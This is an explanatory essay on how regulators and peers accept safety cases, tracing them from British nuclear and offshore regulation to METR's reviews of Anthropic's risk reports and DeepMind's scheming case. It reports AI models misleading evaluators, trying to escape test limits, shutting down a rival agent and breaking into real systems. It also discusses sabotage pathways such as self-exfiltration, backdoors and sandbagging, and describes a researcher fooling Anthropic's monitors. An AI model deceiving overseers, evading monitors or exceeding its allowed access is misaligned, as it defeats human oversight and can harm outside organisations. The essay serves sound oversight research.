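# What makes regulators and scientific peers accept an AI safety case

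## What a safety case is and what it means to accept one

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or another outsider judges it. British nuclear operators have worked this way for about sixty years, and oil, chemical, railway and defence companies followed them. Since 2024 the practice has spread to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, who use safety cases to explain why they think a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

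People, including regulators, can accept a safety case that is wrong or reject one that is right, so it matters why they accept one and what exactly they are accepting.

### The parts of a safety case

The conclusion that the developer wants others to accept is the top claim. Evidence supports it, and an argument explains why that evidence is enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the developer must state the scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. Suppose a company wants to release an AI model as a chemistry tutor. A very small safety case for it might look like this:

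| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model to the public as a chemistry tutor for one year will not give anyone substantial help in making a nerve agent. |
| Scope | The version released in January, used through the company's own website. A new version needs a new case. |
| Evidence | Testers set the model 200 harmless practice tasks, each standing in for a step in making the agent. It completed 6, even after extra training on such tasks. |
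| Argument | The practice tasks are no harder than the real steps, so a model that fails at them would fail at the real thing. The extra training would have brought out any hidden ability. Users have no better way of getting help from the model than the testers had. |

Without the argument, the evidence is only a score of 6 out of 200. A critic would start by questioning the argument. The practice tasks may have been harder than the real steps, or users may connect the model to other software that makes it more capable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call a safety argument of this type an inability argument. They expect the comparison between testers and users to be among its hardest steps to justify, because no team of testers will think of everything. Developers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*,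 found an AI safety case template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument linking the two.

A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". Clymer and colleagues give the example of a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period of use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is far stricter, requiring the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to stay below one in ten million. British law requires operators to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", mostly without setting a single number. Operators may therefore weigh the cost of a further precaution against the risk it would remove.

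### From reactors to oil platforms

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, while Feakins and colleagues date its formal start in Britain to 1965. A reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, had led the government to create a nuclear inspectorate. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that the inspectorate spent the 1960s mainly on the construction and operation of the country's first power reactors. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every nuclear plant to hold a licence. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

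Other industries mostly adopted this approach after disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports along similar lines. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found the same link with accidents. They also found that the new approach suited industries whose technology and organisation kept changing.

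The older approach was a list of fixed rules. Wilkinson quotes a 1965 rule that forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with that rule without judging whether the press is safe. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator has to find the hazards, choose the precautions and explain why they suffice. Once the regulator accepts the explanation, the operator commits an offence by running the plant in a way that departs from it.

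Writing a safety case can reveal hazards. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that, while preparing its case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and then spent about £6 million on modifications. But many people also credited the fixed rules for power presses, enforced by inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. It is still an open question whether safety cases do better than the alternatives. Habli and colleagues found that the evidence consists largely of interviews, anecdotes and plausible reasoning.

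### How safety cases reached frontier AI

The idea of a safety case reached frontier AI largely through two papers published in 2024. In March, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four groups, which they expected developers to rely on in turn as models grew stronger. At first a developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe. When that stops being true, the developer can argue that monitoring and other controls would prevent one, and later that the model can be trusted to behave well even where it could do harm. Eventually humans might have to defer to trustworthy AI advisers. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how a company or a regulator could use a safety case, with the developer writing it, a reviewer examining it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acting on it.

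Both papers justified the proposal by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries, but the analogy has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers know a good deal about how a reactor or an aircraft can fail, whereas an AI model's abilities can emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour varies with the prompt. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to start the argument after the model is built, while safety engineers start at the design stage. Disputes over what counts as a safety case continue.

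The use of safety cases has spread nonetheless. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research subject in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

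### Three things that acceptance can mean

A reviewer who accepts the conclusion agrees that the top claim is true, whatever their reasons. A reviewer who accepts the argument agrees that the document's evidence and reasoning are enough to establish the claim. An official who accepts the case as the basis for a decision allows the system to be used, whether or not they are convinced.

The chemistry tutor example shows that someone can accept a safety case in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a university chemist accepts the top claim because, in her experience, the hardest steps depend on laboratory skill that no written advice can supply. She rejects the company's argument for it, though, because the testers spent only an afternoon on the extra training. A government official reads her comments and remains unsure about the top claim, but still lets the company offer the tutor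 to 5,000 registered students for three months, reasoning that a small, closely watched trial can do little harm. The official has accepted the case for a decision without accepting its argument or its conclusion. Another official might find the argument entirely convincing but refuse permission because the law sets a stricter standard than the one the company chose.

Anyone who accepts the argument is committed to the conclusion, but no other link between the three is automatic. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its offshore inspectors in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". It means that the document contains the required information, shows no obvious breach of the law that the operator has no plan to fix, and makes a reasoned case. The regulations oblige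 the operator to "demonstrate" certain things, and HSE reads that word as "show" rather than "prove". Under this guidance, acceptance does not involve verifying what the operator has written. Wilkinson, however, describes inspectors checking the installation, sometimes before they accept the case and otherwise afterwards. In law, acceptance is a status that an authority confers. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define a "current safety case" as one that the competent authority has accepted.

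None of this makes a case true. A case is true if its top claim is true, and sound if its premises are true and establish that claim. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was approved even though it was false. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case missed obvious risks. Wilkinson reports that inspectors found well-managed installations whose safety cases understated their quality, as well as poor installations whose cases overstated it.

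A clean record over a few years is almost no evidence that a system meets a very low risk limit, so reviewers have to rely mostly on the argument. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one chance in ten million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the real chance were one in a thousand, ten thousand times too high, a century would still pass without such an event about nine times out of ten.

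### Regulators and peers

Regulators have to decide by a deadline. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* reported that after the end of November 1995 it would be an offence to operate an offshore installation without a safety case that HSE had approved. HSE had to assess the whole industry's safety cases before then, and leaving one unread would have had the same effect as refusing it. Wilkinson recalls that HSE reorganised its management and devised new procedures to get through them within fixed time limits. A regulator in this position can't suspend judgement, because delay harms whoever is waiting for approval.

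Scientific peers can leave a question open indefinitely. Decades after safety cases became standard in British industry, Habli and colleagues set out a research programme to find out whether the method works, and no platform had to shut down while they waited for the answer. Peers can also insist on better evidence, or accept one subclaim and doubt the next, while an official usually has to say yes or no to the system as a whole, perhaps with conditions.

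Regulatory science is research done or assessed to support an official decision, under deadlines and legal standards of proof. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, made it a subject of study in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies. In frontier AI, the roles of regulators and scientific peers often overlap. Where no law requires approval, the developer's own board may make the decision, and outside researchers may be the only independent reviewers.

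### How researchers study acceptance

Historians work from archived letters, minutes, drafts and reviewers' comments, which show what people knew and argued about before they knew the outcome. But most safety cases are confidential, as Sujan and colleagues note. Interviews fill some of the gaps. Sirrs (2016) used oral history interviews as well as documents in a doctoral thesis on British health and safety since 1961. But people remember selectively, and those who approved something have reasons to remember approving it carefully. Habli and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the main review of whether safety cases are effective, which relied on published literature and practitioners' reports about their own work.

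Researchers who observe events directly don't have to rely on participants' memories. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades following physicists who search for gravitational waves, attending their meetings and watching them argue over which signals to believe. A researcher could similarly sit in on a safety test or a review committee, if the organisation agrees, and see which objections people raise and which they abandon. Habli and colleagues want more work of this kind because they suspect that published methods have diverged from what engineers do.

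Accident inquiries often uncover more than any outside researcher could. Haddon-Cave's team went through thirty years of the Nimrod's history and learned that officials had signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. No published safety case would contain that detail. But inquiries happen only after failures. If officials approve many safety cases in the same casual way and only one aircraft catches fire, the inquiry will find casual approval behind that accident, and nobody will examine the other cases. Hindsight also distorts how past decisions look. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used records from the official investigation into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. She concluded that engineers and managers had come to treat damage to the rocket's seals as normal through a series of steps that each seemed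 reasonable. The same decisions look reckless to someone who already knows about the explosion.

Sociologists of science guard against this with a rule that David Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, called symmetry in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under this rule, the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs and so, in practice, both the claims that people accepted and those they rejected. Many scholars had explained successful science by evidence and logic, and brought in ambition, politics or social pressure only to explain mistakes. Bloor objected that this left sociology with nothing to study except error. He wanted to include mathematics and natural science, which earlier sociologists of knowledge had largely exempted.

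The rule also has a practical justification. Officials did not know the Nimrod case was false when they signed it off, so its falsity can't explain why they signed. Someone who follows Bloor would ask the same questions about that case and about one that turned out well: who reviewed it, how much time they had, which tests they trusted and why, and what they stood to lose by refusing. The answers can include evidence, since Bloor never held that social causes were the only ones. His critics reply that the rule leaves truth out of the explanation altogether. Researchers studying the newest AI models have little choice but to follow the rule, because nobody yet knows which of the developers' claims are true.

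## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about the catastrophic risks of its Claude models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that legal requirements for independent audits are developing slowly. Company policy therefore determines what METR can see.

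METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all five reviews but was less convinced by the arguments. In May 2026, it agreed with a conclusion but said Anthropic had failed to establish it.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised a full argument about misalignment once a model passed a certain level of capability. No model had yet done so when the company wrote its first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), but it wanted to learn early what such an argument would require. It called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it was not arguing that the risk had fallen below a level fixed in advance. The report describes the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". METR's task was to judge whether that description was accurate, not whether the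 risk was low enough.

The report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine pathways that Anthropic considered for its model Claude Opus 4. Four involve AI research. The model might do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, sabotage particular safety projects, hide back doors in code to help later models, or poison those models' training data. It might also leak secrets to damage its developer, copy itself out of the company and operate alone, or keep running inside the company without permission. The last two are sabotaging research at another large AI developer and distorting decisions in a major government.

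Anthropic estimated how strongly various factors reduced the risk along each pathway. It also made three general claims that counted against all nine:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone prompts it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

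The claims about complex tasks and concealment are inability arguments, in Clymer and colleagues' sense. Only the claim about goals depends on the model's good character.

METR graded every major claim on three criteria. "Adequacy of information" covered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and left no gap that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covered whether the reasoning supported the claim. "Agreement" covered whether METR believed the claim, based on the report's evidence or any other. A reviewer could therefore accept a conclusion but mark down the argument for it, though METR rarely did so in October 2025. It agreed with the overall conclusion, all nine pathway claims and the claim about complex tasks, and "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals.

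METR's main disagreement was about concealment. A model with a complicated plan would probably have to work it out in its chain of thought, the text it writes to itself before answering, and a monitor could read that text. METR objected that a simple thought about a misaligned goal, or about whether a test was under way, might never appear there. In theory, Opus 4 could be doing a lot of this "instinctual" reasoning without Anthropic's tests making it obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given earlier models and the limits of this one, and became only slightly less confident in the report's conclusion. METR also disputed smaller points. For example, Anthropic had cited the fact that malicious prompts could easily trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR saw hardly any connection between the two.

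An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. Issues disappeared partly because Anthropic rewrote passages and partly because it answered METR's questions, such as how it checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Bowman and colleagues say that working with METR and an internal review team led to substantial changes to their list of threats, and to changes in training meant to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. Similarly, Wilkinson's offshore operator found unprotected pipes while writing a safety case. But a reviewer that helps repair an argument and then grades it is partly grading its own work, and the published grades describe the repaired report. METR also conceded at the time that its practices would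 not hold up against a developer that set out to game the review.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the weeks of public use

For its next review, in March 2026, METR published separate assessments of the version it first received and a revised version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the assessment of the original, dated 11 February, so they can now see what the case was like before METR helped with it.

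The subject was again sabotage, this time by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had dropped the pathway about leaks and now made four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave noticeably worse grades. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems with the reasoning behind that conclusion. It fully agreed with Anthropic on only five of the eight pathways. It gave a grade of "uncertain" to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

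One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals came largely from invented scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. If the model recognises that a scenario is a test, its good behaviour there is little evidence of how it would act in real work. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

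The other reason was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, which METR doubted would reveal worrying new abilities. METR wanted predictions that could turn out wrong, such as a list of long tasks the model would fail.

Such evidence is hard to weigh. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work without being noticed. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological faults and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

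METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". A few uneventful weeks are almost no evidence against a rare catastrophe. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, because many users were trying to get as much as they could out of it and somebody would probably have noticed a dramatic advance. They reveal little about hidden goals, since a model that behaves well when it suspects a test could also behave well for a few weeks in public. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

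### A conclusion accepted and an argument refused

In May 2026 METR considered a different danger, that AI might take over scientific research, including research on AI itself, and so produce dangerous advances very fast. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low for Opus 4.6 and anything weaker. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate AI research. It also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the model would not be automating those either.

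By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of independent work, so it could no longer use those tests to show what a model was unable to do. It relied instead on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous reassurance, even though 40% is far from "very low".

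METR thought that the survey's wording could also nudge employees towards understating what the model could do. The title and opening line stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged in a stricter tier of its safety policy. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave a less reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind when they answered, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

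One of the five never directly answered the question, even after follow-up, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and left the issue out of the updated version of its review.

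Even a perfect survey would not have made the argument sound. METR's own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous biology. And even if full automation were ruled out, progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while humans only chose the direction.

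Like the chemist in the earlier example, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only that evidence. METR was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

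METR's grading scheme also has a weakness. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion, or at least likely to change it, so even a very bad argument can avoid a critical grade if outside evidence supports its conclusion. METR acknowledged that without such evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have marked some issues critical if the answer wasn't good enough. The grade for reasoning therefore depends partly on whether METR already believes the conclusion, and a reader who finds no critical issues in the table could easily think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

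### The August 2026 report and its two reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) attributes the change to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in tests Anthropic had designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents had to compete for resources in a shared workspace, the model shut down a rival.

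The new argument adopted some of METR's earlier points. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed, and might deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic also distinguished known misalignment from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that affects everything a model does from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

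METR followed on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had kept out of the public version.

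Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a more serious complaint than a flaw in any single test, because a result of "low" is hardly evidence if the method would probably have produced it even when the risk was high. And, as Clymer and colleagues foresaw, a conclusion that depends on a model's weakness stops being valid as models improve.

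In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

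METR had much more evidence this time. It had spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, and published the results on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with considerable uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI still contributed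 mainly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone.

In May, METR objected that research could speed up dramatically without full automation. By November, it had found that research was moving twice as fast with humans still in charge. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, went further than the official review and wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

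| Review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the argument | What supported METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed: very low | Mostly adequate, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues | Anthropic's evidence, the models' limited capabilities, experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed: very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims | Anthropic's evidence, plus weeks of public use without a major incident |
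| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed: very low | Inadequate | METR's own tests, plus months of public use |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Agreed, as a best guess: low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | The models' limited capabilities |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July 2026 | Agreed: low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff |

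### What METR may see and what it may publish

METR has always seen more than the public. For the 2025 pilot it received the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also asked it to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR found small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much Anthropic had scaled up the training of Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. In March 2026 METR counted five redactions, none of which influenced its conclusions much.

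A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact parts of METR's May 2026 review or veto its publication. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and said it hoped to limit the company's future powers to redaction. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made it harder to veto the review unnoticed. Anthropic still had the veto in October. It again redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.

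For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions.

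Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can't judge how useful the redacted details would be to a competitor without seeing them.

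Deeper access thus left readers with less of METR's reasoning. METR had seen only a report when it wrote the October review, which gives all of its reasoning. It had seen much more by the November review, but much of the support for its conclusions is missing from the version readers get. They can accept those conclusions on METR's word, but they can't see enough of the argument to accept it on its merits.

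METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, shows that other terms are possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's, and it gave each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR (2026), had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise, which it could not have said about the November assessment of Anthropic.

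A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher, playing a rogue model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning can be monitored, would find the same attack very hard. METR would not have learned how easily the monitors failed by reading Anthropic's documents.

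In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Six METR staff are to have this access, according to Mother Jones. The November assessment was a separate project that had begun earlier.

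### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because bank supervisors work for the government and can trigger legal consequences, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, since it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands.

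Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence rules that accountants must follow when they audit a company. METR also accepts tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, although it refuses cash from these companies. It confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges considers this position ethically reasonable but does not think it amounts to independence.

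The argument about grants is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR split off from. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient supported, and suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He and three others wrote the 2025 pilot report, the first that METR reviewed.

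McCandlish answered for Anthropic in November that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. METR's published record gives the claim of independence some support, because METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and another far from adequate, and suggested that the company had crossed its own warning line. METR's researchers also seem to have changed their minds when they saw the data, since Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But a finding that Claude speeds up research may also help Anthropic, which is about to sell shares to the public.

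METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions five times out of five, which proves little either way. We would expect this if the conclusions were true, but also if METR were strict about reasoning and lenient about conclusions. Gyges's point about power holds even if METR is entirely honest, because METR can publish criticism only within the terms Anthropic sets and can't stop a release. Reviewers who depend on the company they review are a familiar problem in other industries, and this problem contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

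Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) raised a doubt that would remain even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying, because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accepted rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught models to do well on them.

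### Faults that earlier assurances missed

Anthropic also disclosed a failure unrelated to misalignment in its August 2026 report. The company uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a gap in these filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

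METR could not easily have caught this in any of its five reviews, because none covered the filters. The 2025 pilot left out the risk that a model could help novices make biological weapons. In May 2026 METR said it had not reviewed the February risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. A reader who knew only that an outside body had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports might have wrongly assumed that METR's agreement extended to the filters.

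Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to find a fault in its own search for security incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

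The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR counted the lack of major incidents in public use in that model's favour. Anthropic's files already contained a record of the break-in, but no one had noticed it.

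## Google DeepMind's scheming case and the dispute over what counts as a safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that anyone could examine, whereas METR could review Anthropic's arguments only on terms Anthropic set. In April 2026, a team of outsiders assessed Google DeepMind's case by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They praised it as unusually explicit but found it fell well short of what those industries would require before putting a dangerous system into use.

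Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out their safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that current models, including the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developer did not intend while appearing to comply.

### Two abilities a schemer would need

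Phuong and colleagues did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good aims, which would have been much harder. They allowed that it might be misaligned and made an inability argument:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about itself and its surroundings and put them to use.
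2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests of stealth and on tests of situational awareness, so it lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming.

In the first step, DeepMind set a high threshold for stealth. It reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar supervision would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to succeed. It set the threshold for situational awareness at only a basic level.

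If a schemer needs both stealth and situational awareness, the safety case still holds when the tests are wrong about one of them. Suppose a model fails the tests for both abilities, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has each ability anyway, and the two mistakes are independent. The chance that it has both is then 1%. If either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, the chance that the model could cause it would be 19%. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could hide both abilities at once.

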